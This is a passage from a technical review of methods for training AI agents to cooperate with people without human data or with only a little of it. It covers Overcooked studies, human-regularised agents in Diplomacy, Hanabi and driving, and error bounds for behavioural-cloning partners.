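Carroll and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their clone had helped only because it was random. The first was that population-based training is supposed to produce more robust agents than self-play, but their population-trained agents had the same problems with unfamiliar partners. This is weak evidence, because the population had only three members. Strouse and colleagues suspect that such a small population lost its variety, and their own population of 32 did significantly better than self-play.

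Second, the planning agents did badly with the held-out clone even though they could work out a move from any situation, so unfamiliar situations should not have been the problem. This is better evidence that an agent needs the right expectations about its partner as well as broad experience. But the planner failed mainly because it expected too fast a partner, and a slow simulated partner might have corrected that without any human data.

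Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score. FCP's results support this. FCP did better with people than BCP did, even though none of its training partners had learned from people. An agent can therefore learn to cooperate well in this game without a partner trained on human recordings.

The clone's randomness may not be why BCP works, since a human-like partner and a varied set of partners could help for different reasons. FCP's weaker partners may also resemble people in one important way, their slowness. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) reports that people choose to wait in about 55% of timesteps because the game runs so fast, while a well-trained self-play agent never waits. It found little difference in strategy between the two. If people differ from self-play agents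 in Overcooked mainly by being slower, a half-trained agent that takes twice as long over each soup is already a rough model of a person. Some of FCP's success would then come from training with partners that resemble people, even though it uses no human data.

Training an agent with a partner that is as unpredictable as the clone but not based on people could separate the explanations. The partner could be a self-play agent that takes enough random actions to be as unpredictable as the clone. If the resulting agent did as well with people as a BCP agent, the clone's resemblance to people would have added nothing. Neither Carroll's team nor Strouse's ran this comparison.

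E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training) is a form of self-play that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains a network to predict them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) included E3T in a study with 80 people, where it scored higher than every other method tested. An agent trained with added randomness can evidently perform well without human data. But the study included no BCP agent, and the prediction network may account for some of E3T's success.

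There is also evidence that resemblance to people matters. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that builds a set of simulated partners with deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people on Coordination Ring, only CoMeDi's agent scored higher with people than an expert human partner did, although the result was only just significant (p = .045). The researchers then examined situations where the right move depends on the convention, to find out whether the agent had found a human-like convention or had simply seen more situations. They concluded that people follow several conventions, and that the agent did well both because it had discovered more than one of them and because it coped better when people departed from them.

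This supports Strouse's argument for varied partners but suggests that the variety has to include what people do. The preference for BCP over population play at equal scores suggests the same. On present evidence, experience with varied partners probably explains most of the gain over self-play in Overcooked, but how much human-like behaviour contributes is unknown.

### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

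Carroll and colleagues also suggested training a single agent to play on arbitrary layouts. They thought it might then have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use, and self-play might work after all.

Jha and colleagues tested much the same idea six years later under the name cross-environment cooperation (CEC). The agent trains only with its own copy, but the kitchen changes from game to game. Where FCP averages the return over partners, CEC averages it over layouts m:

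J_CEC(π) = E_m[J_m(π, π)]

To make a new kitchen, a program takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, clears out everything else, and places onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random. It ensures that the players can reach at least one of each, and rotates the map by 90 degrees half the time. It can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The agent trained on these for 3 billion timesteps, but not on the five standard layouts.

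Jha and colleagues offer an explanation for why training in new kitchens prepares an agent for new partners. An agent trained in one kitchen can learn a fixed sequence, such as going to the third cell from the left and pressing "interact", which fails when a partner pushes it off its route. That sequence is useless in a new kitchen, so the agent has to learn what pots and onions are for.

In Counter Circuit, for example, one self-play agent had learned to go round clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled to work together. A CEC agent could cooperate with either. It also spread its time more evenly over the kitchen and most often visited the places next to the pots, ingredients and serving area.

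In the study with people, 40 participants played on Counter Circuit and 40 on Coordination Ring, in games of 200 timesteps. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP (p < .001), although the FCP agents had trained on those layouts and CEC had not. It scored lower than E3T, but participants rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable, and it had the fewest collisions with them. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may adapt too readily, since following a person with a poor plan loses points. Its scores were also still rising when training ended, so it might have done better with more training.

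The results were more one-sided on 100 newly generated kitchens, where FCP and E3T agents that had each trained on a single layout scored zero. This is a practical argument against varying only the partner, because a designer would have to build a new set of partners and train again for every kitchen. The same objection applies to the 2019 form of BCP, which also needs recordings from each kitchen.

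Combining varied layouts with varied partners proved difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner to CEC, the average score on the five standard layouts fell from 131 to 28 when paired with separately trained agents. The combined agent reached only half of CEC's reward in the same training time. The researchers thought it probably needed a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* presents a version that works, called cross-environment co-play (CECP). It follows the two stages of FCP but runs both on generated kitchens. The pool of partners consists of an early, a middle and a late checkpoint from each of six self-play agents. The new agent must also predict the game's state at the next timestep, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move because both players' actions affect that state. Scores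 fell when the researchers removed this task.

The partners helped in a simpler game, where two agents choose between two goals and earn a reward only if they go to the same one. With an unfamiliar partner and goals in new positions, CEC scored about half as much as CECP. Changing the environment had not stopped self-play agents from forming private conventions about which goal to choose.

The researchers then tested CECP with 73 people. Each person played one game with each of six agents, on Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring: CECP, CEC, FCP, CoMeDi and two others trained without human data. CECP scored significantly higher than the rest, and participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

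The CECP agent also appears to adapt to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the nearer pot needs two more onions and the farther pot needs one. With a well-trained partner, the agent puts its onion in the nearer pot, apparently because the partner is likely to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

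The researchers trained a classifier to predict the partner's training stage from the agent's internal memory, and applied it to games with people. The people it grouped with the fully trained agents reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. Although loose, this match gives some support to FCP's assumption that checkpoints can stand in for different levels of human skill.

The comparison includes no BCP agent, so it does not show how CECP would do against an agent trained with human data. The researchers fitted two clones per layout to the recordings from the 2019 study and used one as a test partner, but they report no agent trained with the other. The comparison also omits E3T, the highest scorer in the 2025 study.

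FCP beat BCP, CEC beat FCP and CECP beat CEC, but these results don't establish that CEC or CECP would beat BCP, because the FCP agents in the later studies were new implementations that trained on one layout each. The CECP researchers also describe populations of eight agents, compared with 32 in the original. In Strouse's tests, FCP delivered 9.1 soups with eight self-play runs and 10.6 with 32. A good BCP agent might also have been competitive on Coordination Ring, where the BCP agents from Carroll's team scored higher with people than pairs of people did. It would probably have done less well on Counter Circuit, where the team's clone was poor.

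### What simulated partners may leave out

Strouse and colleagues point out that their method, FCP, needs a known and fixed reward. If that reward does not match how people approach the task, FCP and any other method that uses no human data may produce poor partners.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from *Overcooked* kitchens with two kinds of soup, in which a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The FCP agent still adds onions to the same pot, and the resulting mixed soup matches no order and earns nothing. The agent's training partners had all learned to maximise the official score, so it had never worked with someone who wanted something else. A designer could add simulated partners that prefer tomatoes, but would have to think of that preference first, whereas recordings of human play would reveal it.

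Strouse and colleagues were also unsure whether 32 self-play agents would be enough in more complex games, where the number of possible conventions can grow quickly. Ten independent choices with two options each allow 1,024 combinations, and 32 fully trained agents can represent at most 32 of them. An agent may not need to meet every combination, because it can learn to watch for each choice separately, but the researchers thought the necessary population might become unrealistically large. They also noted that choosing partners by hand takes time and can introduce the researchers' own biases. They suggested that training could instead reward partners for behaving differently from one another.

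Even a very large population might not contain the conventions that people use. In the lever game, more seeds would cover the nine 1-point levers more evenly, but no agent would prefer the tenth. Untrained checkpoints wouldn't help either, because they pull every lever equally often, so a 1-point lever has a higher expected score with them. An FCP agent would therefore pull one of the nine, and would score nothing with people who had used reasoning to choose the tenth.

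In a related objection, Yang and colleagues argue that training without human data will not be enough for tasks that depend on the particular ways people fall short of optimal play. A half-trained agent makes mistakes because it has not finished learning, whereas people have habits and biases that persist with practice. Nothing in self-play would lead an agent to develop the same ones.

Their own experiments suggest that Overcooked is a poor place to test this objection. They trained agents for many layouts at once and tested them with a simulated human partly fitted to real data. A self-play agent did better than one trained with an ordinary clone, because the clone was too weak to complete a single delivery when paired with a copy of itself. They concluded that, without a good human model, assuming an optimal partner works well in this game.

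## The case for combining a little human data with simulation

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary clone had to learn from a small set of recordings both how to make and deliver soup and how people's play differs from an ideal player's. Self-play can teach an agent to make soup without any recordings. The researchers therefore argue that scarce human data should be used to learn what a simulator can't supply.

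There are several ways to combine human data with simulation. The clone can start as a self-play agent and then learn human habits. A single model can learn from simulated and human games together and then generate many different partners. Or the agent can train in simulation with a penalty for straying too far from what people do.

### Starting the clone from a self-play agent

Cloning normally starts from a network with random weights, which gives every action a similar probability. Yang and colleagues treat this starting point as a prior, i.e. an assumption about people made before seeing any data. Random weights amount to assuming that people act at random. That is a poor guess, because even weak players are trying to score, and their play is usually closer to optimal than to random. The optimal behaviour prior starts the clone from a trained self-play agent instead:

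```
self_play ← agent trained with its own copy on many layouts
clone     ← network with the weights of self_play
clone     ← behavioural cloning on the recordings, from those weights
agent     ← reinforcement learning on many layouts, with clone as partner
```

The clone can already complete a delivery before it learns from any recordings, so the recordings only have to adjust its play. In one variant, the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last, which meant the recordings could change how the clone chose its actions but not how it represented the kitchen.

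They trained the self-play agent for 600 million timesteps on kitchens drawn from a set of about 10¹³. The clone learned from 40 games of 400 timesteps, each in a different kitchen. Counting both cooks, that makes 32,000 examples, slightly fewer than Carroll's team had for one layout. The clone also received the full map, because it would be hard to design a summary by hand that works in every kitchen.

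The games came from a simulated human, and no people took part. The simulated human picks its next task, plans a path to it, and waits in half of all timesteps, a proportion fitted to data from real players.

On five new layouts, where the ordinary clone failed to deliver any soup, the clones that started from self-play came much closer to the simulated human's score. The cross-entropy loss did not reflect this difference: it was 1.60 for the ordinary clone, 1.70 for the improved one and 1.61 for the version with frozen layers. The ordinary clone had a low loss because it predicted "wait" too often. A low loss is not evidence that a clone can cook, because a model that always gave waiting a probability of 0.5 and each other action 0.1, whatever was happening in the kitchen, would average about 1.50 with this player.

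The researchers then trained an agent with each clone and tested it with the simulated human. Training with the ordinary clone had given worse results than self-play. The agents trained with the improved clones scored highest on almost all the layouts, though sometimes by a slim margin. They kept out of their partner's way, while the self-play agents often forced their partner to change course. On most layouts, the agents trained with the improved clones also matched or beat agents that had trained on the test layout itself, using recordings from it.

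The simulated human suits this method unusually well because it is a competent planner that often pauses, and a self-play agent already predicts most of its behaviour apart from the pauses. Preliminary tests with two other simulated humans that also made noisy choices gave similar results, but real people might have habits further from optimal play. With little data, the clone would fall back on optimal play in any situation the recordings did not cover. This is a reasonable prediction of what people do in a small kitchen, but a worse one where they follow a convention that self-play does not find.

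### A model that generates many partners

An ordinary clone also merges all the recorded players into one. If half of them go round Coordination Ring clockwise and half anticlockwise, a clone without memory may choose its direction again at each step, which no real player does.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace the clone with a model that can produce many partners, each with a consistent style. They call the method GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation).

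The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes a recorded game τ and summarises the player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z. Since one game can't determine a style exactly, the encoder gives a probability distribution q(z | τ) over possible styles. The decoder predicts each action from z and the player's history h up to that point. Training maximises

E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, hₜ) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

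where the average is over styles z drawn from q(z | τ). (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, apparently by mistake.) The first term is the cloning objective with z as an additional clue. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and N(0, I) is a standard bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

The divergence term keeps the styles of different games close together, so a randomly drawn z should give a plausible player, sometimes one whose style falls between the recorded ones. Without the term, the encoder could give each game its own isolated code, and a z drawn from the gaps between codes would produce nonsensical play.

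To train the agent, the program draws a new z for each game and keeps it fixed until the game ends. If μ_z is the partner with style z, the agent's objective is

J_GAMMA(π) = E_z[ J(π, μ_z) ]

This gives the agent a continuous range of partners, rather than the finite list used in FCP. In both methods, the agent's input does not identify the partner.

The model can learn from simulated games, human games or both. In the combined version, the researchers first train it on 100,000 games between simulated agents, then adjust the decoder using the human games. They also encode the human games, calculate the average style z̄, and draw training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). The partners are as varied as before, but they now centre on human styles.

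Adjusting the encoder as well was risky with so little data. In an earlier round of tests with people, it cut the score on one layout from 104 to 34. A stronger divergence penalty later solved most of the problem.

#### The study with people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific to play 60-second games with different agents in random order. The study used Counter Circuit and a new variant called Multi-strategy Counter, in which the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a dish. The human data were the 15 games recorded in 2019 for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter games of about 400 timesteps each for the new layout.

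The table shows the average scores with people. MEP, or maximum entropy population, extends FCP by rewarding the population for varied play.

| The agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of the FCP population | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 27 |
| Generative model of the CoMeDi population | 72 | 35 |
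| MEP population | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of the MEP population | 81 | 88 |
| Human clone (behavioural cloning play) | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of human games | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the MEP population, adjusted to human games | 91 | 93 |

BCP beat FCP on both layouts, the reverse of what Strouse's team had reported. But the FCP population was smaller than Strouse's, drawn from only 8 self-play runs, and the BCP agent used more human data. The smaller population probably explains only part of the reversal, since cutting the number of runs to 8 had a modest effect in Strouse's tests.

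Human data was most useful on Multi-strategy Counter, where BCP outscored every agent trained directly with a simulated population. On Counter Circuit, BCP scored well below MEP. One explanation is that the more ways there are to play in a kitchen, the more likely a simulated population is to miss the ones people use. For example, the CoMeDi population never learned to cook with tomatoes, and a generative model trained on its games could not learn to either.

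The combined agent had the highest average score on both layouts. Liang and colleagues report that it surpassed the most competitive baselines by 60% and 43%, but these margins are hard to reconcile with their table of scores. On Counter Circuit, its average in the table is 20% higher than that of the best agent trained without a generative model. On Multi-strategy Counter, the best such agent is BCP, and the combined agent's 9% lead over it is not significant (p = .43).

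The combined agent outscored the agent trained on the MEP model alone by 10 points on Counter Circuit, about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, and by 5 points on Multi-strategy Counter, about 1.2 times. Adding human data to the simulation therefore probably helped on Counter Circuit. The benefit is less clear on Multi-strategy Counter, even though human data had done so well by itself there. The generative model of the MEP population may already have produced good partners on that layout.

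### Penalising departures from human play

The optimal behaviour prior and GAMMA both use recordings to build a better partner. In human regularisation, the clone need not be the partner at all. It serves as a reference policy, π_BC, and the agent maximises

J(π, ρ) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_BC)

where λ sets the price of departing from human play. At λ = 0, the agent is free to develop any convention that scores well with its partner ρ. When λ is very large, it copies the clone, mistakes included.

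The effect of values in between is easiest to see in a single decision. If action a has an expected value of Q(a), the best policy under the penalty is

π(a) ∝ π_BC(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose A nine times out of ten and B once, but B is worth one point more. The agent chooses B 11% of the time with λ = 10, 23% with λ = 1, and 86% with λ = 0.25. If A and B were worth the same, the agent would choose each as often as people do, for any λ above zero.

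Combining human data with simulation suits conventions well, because equally good options earn the same reward and the clone can indicate which one people tend to choose. A weak clone might be enough, since the agent learns to play well from the reward and needs the clone mainly to break ties.

#### Diplomacy

The same penalty can apply to the simulated partners, with a λ of their own. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that several familiar methods are special cases of this setup. If λ is very large for everyone, all players imitate people. If it is zero for everyone, they look for an equilibrium of the game and ignore human habits, as in self-play. If it is very large for the partners and zero for the agent, the agent learns a best response to a clone, which is behavioural cloning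 play.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres but need each other's support to win them. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier agent trained by self-play was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. Starting self-play from a human clone improved its results with human-like players, but the resulting policies still drifted from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the penalty throughout training.

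On each turn, the program simulates all seven players as they repeatedly adjust their moves to one another. It draws each player's λ from a range, because people stick to common habits to different degrees. The clone therefore constrains the simulated players as well as the agent, but the agent chooses its actual move with a low λ, so it departs from human habits more readily than the other players in the simulation do.

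The researchers entered two versions of the agent in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six anonymous humans. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. This is strong evidence that a regularised agent can do well with real people, although a high score in Diplomacy also reflects skill at beating them.

#### Hanabi

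Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the penalty first to the simulated partner and then to the agent. They trained a behavioural clone on about 240,000 games from a public website, in which pairs averaged 15.9 points. The clone averaged 19.7 when paired with a copy of itself, partly because it always took its most likely action, but it was too weak to represent strong players.

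To improve it, the researchers added search. Before each move, the program generates hands the player might be holding, plays out thousands of continuations, and weighs the results against the clone's probabilities using the formula above. Values of λ from about 1 to 10 produced players of different strengths that still played like people. A new network trained to imitate these search-based players had average scores between 21.8 and 22.7 when playing with a copy of itself.

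The agent then trained with this stronger partner under a light penalty of λ = 0.1. With this penalty, if people make one move a hundredth as often as another, the agent prefers the rarer move only if its expected score is more than 0.46 points higher. During games with people, the agent also searched before each move to catch blunders in unfamiliar situations, this time with a penalty for departing from its own trained policy.

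The paper compares the regularised agent with a standard BCP agent, which it calls BR-BC. In the first study, 56 people of mixed ability each played with both agents and with a human expert. They averaged 17.2 points with the regularised agent, 16.7 with the BCP agent and 14.5 with the expert. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5, so the study can't show which of the two agents is better.

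In the second study, experts played more than 110 games with each agent. They averaged 22.2 points and reached a perfect score in 32% of games with the regularised agent, compared with 21.2 points (p = .097) and 23% of games (p = .058) with the BCP agent. Regularisation may well have helped, but the evidence is weak, and Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test the three steps separately.

Nor is this a case of a little human data. The researchers name the large amount they needed as the method's main limitation.

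### Half an hour of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how little human data is enough. It uses a driving simulator and a method called "spiced self-play". The agent earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward doesn't cover speed, lanes or giving way, so an agent trained on it alone may drive aggressively and squeeze through narrow gaps.

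The human data comes from nine-second scenes that the self-driving car company Waymo recorded with its vehicles and published. The researchers trained a clone on the recorded car's human driving in 200 scenes, or 30 minutes. A single policy then learned to control every road user in the simulator, up to 32 at a time, with a penalty of λ = 0.075, so the clone constrains both the agent and its simulated partners. Training covered 20 billion timesteps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

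Their penalty uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_BC ‖ π). It is largest when the agent rules out something people do, whereas the Diplomacy penalty is largest when the agent does something people almost never do.

The researchers tested each agent in 10,000 new scenes, where it drove one car and everyone else followed their recorded paths. The imitation model in the last two rows needs much more data and learns only from human driving.

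| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation from 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
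| Imitation from 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much data cut them no further. The clone trained on those 30 minutes reached its goal safely in only 37% of scenes, so the agent must have learned most of its driving skill in simulation. We would expect this from the argument for combining human data with simulation.

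The proportion of fully successful drives hardly changed, however, because the agents with human data left the road more often. With ten minutes of data, that proportion fell. The main gain was rarer and milder collisions. The share of at-fault collisions above 15 miles per hour dropped from 23% to 2%.

Some of this gain probably comes from driving more slowly. The agents trained with human data took 64 timesteps on average to finish, compared with 38 for pure self-play. A designer might get part of the same benefit without recordings by penalising high speed. The agents trained with human data also followed human paths more closely, with an average sideways error of 1.3 metres instead of 2.4, but this difference also depends partly on speed, because fast cars swerve round traffic more.

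The experiment involved no live drivers, and a recorded driver cannot brake or give way in response to an agent. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, the regularised agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, about the same as the 2.7% rate for the imitation model trained on 52 days of data.

The 30-minute figure also covers only the driving that the clone imitated. The simulator took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, equivalent to 125 hours of traffic. With only 10 scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%, even with the same clone. Maps and destinations are cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but they are still real-world data.

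Other researchers have used far more human driving data for the same purpose. *SPACeR* (2025) also trains driving agents by self-play, but uses a large pretrained model of human driving as its reference. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, that model was trained on all 500,000 of Waymo's training scenes.

### The need for a simulator and a shared reward

One objection is that these methods need a good simulator and a reward that measures what people want. If the simulator is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task, and a few recordings are unlikely to correct the error.

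The combined approach needs a simulator, but so do behavioural cloning play and FCP. Pure imitation can do without one, but it needs a lot of human data, as the driving results show. Cornelisse and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where simulation takes few resources and there are clear measures of good behaviour.

The objection about the reward is weaker when the reward is merely incomplete, because the clone can supply preferences that the reward leaves out. In the driving experiment, the reward had no terms for following distance or giving way at junctions, yet the agents trained with human data kept more distance and gave way more often.

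A reward that conflicts with what a person wants, as with the cook who avoids onions, is harder to deal with. Under the optimal behaviour prior, the clone starts as a player that maximises only the official score, and changing that would require enough recordings of such cooks. A single clone used for human regularisation would barely reflect the preference if few people shared it. GAMMA could in principle represent it as one style among many, and the agent would learn to leave the onions out because a ruined soup earns nothing. But the agent would still be maximising the official score, and none of these studies tested agents with people who wanted something else.

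## How errors in the human model carry over to the agent

A clone fitted to a few games mispredicts some of what people do, and an agent that trains with it can learn to depend on those mistakes. Carroll and colleagues found that a crude clone was still a better training partner than a copy of the agent, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a clone that could not deliver soup was a worse partner than a copy. How accurate a clone has to be depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does and how often the agent ends up in situations where the clone predicts badly.

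### A worst-case bound on the loss

Take a game of T timesteps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and ignore discounting. Let ρ_H be the human's policy and ρ_C the clone's, and assume for now that both depend only on the current situation. Suppose that in every situation s,

½ Σ_b |ρ_H(b | s) − ρ_C(b | s)| ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the two policies. It is the probability that the two partners choose different actions when their random choices are matched as closely as possible. If ε = 0.01 and we ran the same game twice with this matching, once with the human and once with the clone, the partners would have at most a 1% chance of acting differently at each timestep until the games diverged.

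Let the same agent π play in both games. The probability that they have diverged by timestep t is at most tε. Until then they earn the same rewards, and afterwards they differ by at most 1 per timestep. Adding up over the game gives

|J(π, ρ_H) − J(π, ρ_C)| ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

Now let π_H be the best response to the human and π_C the best response to the clone. What the agent loses by training with the clone splits into three parts:

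J(π_H, ρ_H) − J(π_C, ρ_H) =
[J(π_H, ρ_H) − J(π_H, ρ_C)] + [J(π_H, ρ_C) − J(π_C, ρ_C)] + [J(π_C, ρ_C) − J(π_C, ρ_H)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy does better with the clone than π_C. Each of the other two is at most εT(T + 1)/2, so the total loss is at most εT(T + 1), or roughly T²ε.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of result the simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. It applies here because behavioural cloning play treats the partner as part of the environment, so an error in the clone is an error in the simulator. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a similar limit for an imitator that plays the game itself. If it makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters, it can score up to T²ε less than the teacher over T steps,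 because one mistake may lead it into situations the teacher never encountered.

The 2019 tests lasted 400 timesteps. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,600, which is useless because an agent can lose at most 400, the total reward available. The bound drops below 400 only when ε is under 0.0025. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the maximum, ε would have to be 0.00025, or one different action in 4,000. Replacing tε with 1 − 0.99ᵗ, a tighter limit on the probability that the games have diverged, still leaves the bound at about 606 for ε = 0.01, above the maximum loss.

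The bound is so loose because it covers games in which one unexpected action can ruin everything that follows. In Overcooked, the pair can usually recover. If one action by the partner can change the expected future reward by at most c, the loss is at most 2cTε, which grows with T instead of T². Suppose a good pair delivers 12 soups in 400 timesteps and an unexpected action delays them by five timesteps. The delay loses them 0.15 soups, so with c = 0.15 and ε = 0.01 the agent loses at most 1.2 soups, a tenth of the score. A clone can therefore be useful without being accurate enough for the general guarantee, provided the pair can recover quickly from its errors.

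### Errors in situations the agent seeks out

Both bounds assume that ε holds in every situation, which nobody checks. Researchers usually measure a clone's fit by its average loss on held-out recordings, which also come from games between people. The agent plays differently from a person, so it leads its partner into different situations.

The clone's average error is Σ_s d(s)ε(s), where d(s) is the share of timesteps that a pair spends in situation s and ε(s) is the clone's error there. Suppose people spend one timestep in a thousand in some situation, and the clone's error there is 0.5. That situation adds 0.0005 to the average error in games between people. If the agent spends a fifth of its time there, the situation adds 0.1, or 200 times as much.

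The agent's training makes this kind of shift likely. Reinforcement learning tries many ways of playing and keeps those that score well with the clone. This tends to steer the agent toward situations where the clone is more helpful than a person would be, and away from those where it is less helpful, so errors of the second kind do less harm. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning "will exploit" the clone's errors in unfamiliar situations. As a result, the agent's score with the clone is likely to overstate how well it will do with people.

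For example, the recordings might contain no games in which one player blocks the dish dispenser. The clone's reaction to being blocked would then have little basis in the data. If the clone happened to turn away and fill a pot, the agent could learn to stand at the dispenser whenever a pot needed filling. A real person would probably wait or try to get past.

The 2019 clones still predicted people's actions fairly well in games with agents, which is some evidence that the clones can handle the change of partner. But this result is another average, and the clones could still make large errors in the few situations that an agent exploits.

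### A small error can reverse the best response

Suppose an agent repeatedly meets people in a passage, and they pass on the left 45% of the time and on the right 55%. The agent must choose in advance which side to leave free. It earns 1 point if the person takes that side and 0 if they collide. Leaving the left free earns 0.45 points per meeting on average and leaving the right free earns 0.55, so the best response is always to leave the right free.

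Now suppose that in the small sample available for cloning, people happened to pass on the left 55% of the time. The best response to this clone is to keep the left free. The agent scores 0.55 with the clone, the same as the ideal agent would score with people, so the problem can't be detected from its training score. With people it scores 0.45, almost a fifth less.

The size of the clone's error is a poor predictor of how many points the agent loses. A clone that passes on the left 51% of the time is wrong by only 6 percentage points, but the agent loses the full 0.1 points per meeting. A clone that passes on the left 10% of the time is wrong by 35 percentage points, but the agent loses nothing because the clone still favours the same side as people.

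To find out how many observations would settle the direction, note that a proportion estimated from n independent observations has a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55 / n). The sample favours the correct side 95% of the time if the true proportion is 1.645 standard deviations away from one half, which requires

n = 1.645² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.05² ≈ 268

About 270 observations are needed. If people passed on the left 30% of the time, about 14 would be enough. If they did so 48% of the time, about 1,700 would be needed, though choosing the wrong side would then lose only 0.04 points per meeting.

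These numbers assume that every observation is independent. If each person has a fixed habit, 270 passes by ten people provide no more information than ten independent observations. Carroll's team fitted each clone to about eight two-player games. About a quarter of samples of 16 people with fixed habits would have a majority favouring the wrong side, and nearly a fifth would be evenly split.

An agent could avoid the gamble by waiting to see which way the person is going. It will learn to do this only if its training partner gives the same early signs as a person, and if waiting loses less reward than the collisions it prevents.

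### Loops, and partners who adapt

In the 2019 simulations, a wrong prediction sometimes ruined the rest of the game. The planning agent that relied on the training clone often got stuck in loops with the held-out clone until the game ended, and the pair scored little or nothing. Carroll's team had made the clones always take their most likely action to keep the calculations manageable.

According to the researchers, these loops occurred because neither player ever acted at random. If the planner predicts that its partner will step aside and the partner stays put, the situation does not change, so the planner makes the same wrong prediction and the same move again.

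The BCP agents faced the same mismatch between clones and handled it much better, probably in part because their training clone sampled its actions from its predicted probabilities. The agents therefore encountered many small, unexpected variations in their partner's behaviour during training, and a stand-off with such a partner tends to end on its own.

Some errors would remain however many games the researchers recorded. The 2019 clone responds only to the current situation, while a person's next move also depends on what has happened earlier in the game. If h is that history, a clone without memory can at best learn the average

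ρ_C(b | s) = Σ_h P(h | s) · ρ_H(b | s, h)

Suppose half the people in some situation have learned to keep the agent's route clear and half have not. The clone steps aside half the time, no matter how long it has played with the agent. Because the clone cannot learn from what the agent does early in the game, the agent gains nothing in training from being predictable or making its intentions clear. The agent might then be a poor partner for someone who would have learned from that behaviour.

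Carroll and colleagues suggest giving the clone a memory or building an explicit model of how people learn. Either approach would also require suitable recordings, because in games between two people, the players adapt to each other and not to the agent.

### Testing agents in unusual situations

Rare failures barely affect an average score, so a user study can easily miss them. In early trials with real players, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) also found that people's play varied too much to compare agents without a very large sample. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, they tested agents the way programmers test software, with small tests for unusual inputs.

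Each test puts the agent in a specific situation where the right behaviour is obvious to a person, and checks whether the agent does it within a time limit. There are three kinds:

- **Unfamiliar situations.** For example, a finished soup is standing on a counter, the agent is holding the wrong object, or there is an unusual number of objects lying around. The right response hardly depends on who the partner is.
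- **Unusual partners.** The partner might block the dispenser the agent needs, in which case the agent should take the item from a counter instead.
- **Unusual partners that the agent has to remember.** The partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over its work.

The researchers varied the starting positions in each test, because small changes that should not matter can alter a trained agent's behaviour. They ran each test 50 times on four new layouts. To fit the clones, they collected 28 to 31 games between people on each layout, about twice as many as in 2019.

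As an alternative to cloning, the researchers built a rule-based human model. It lists the tasks that need doing, chooses one and plans a path. Its settings, which they fitted to the recordings, control how far ahead it plans, how often it pauses and how readily it gives way. They call it a theory of mind model because it can reason about what its partner is doing. The table shows the percentage of tests that the human models themselves passed.

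| Human model | Unfamiliar situations | Unusual partners | Unusual partners, memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone on each layout | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| Rule-based model fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% |
| Rule-based model at its most capable | 86% | 95% | 75% |

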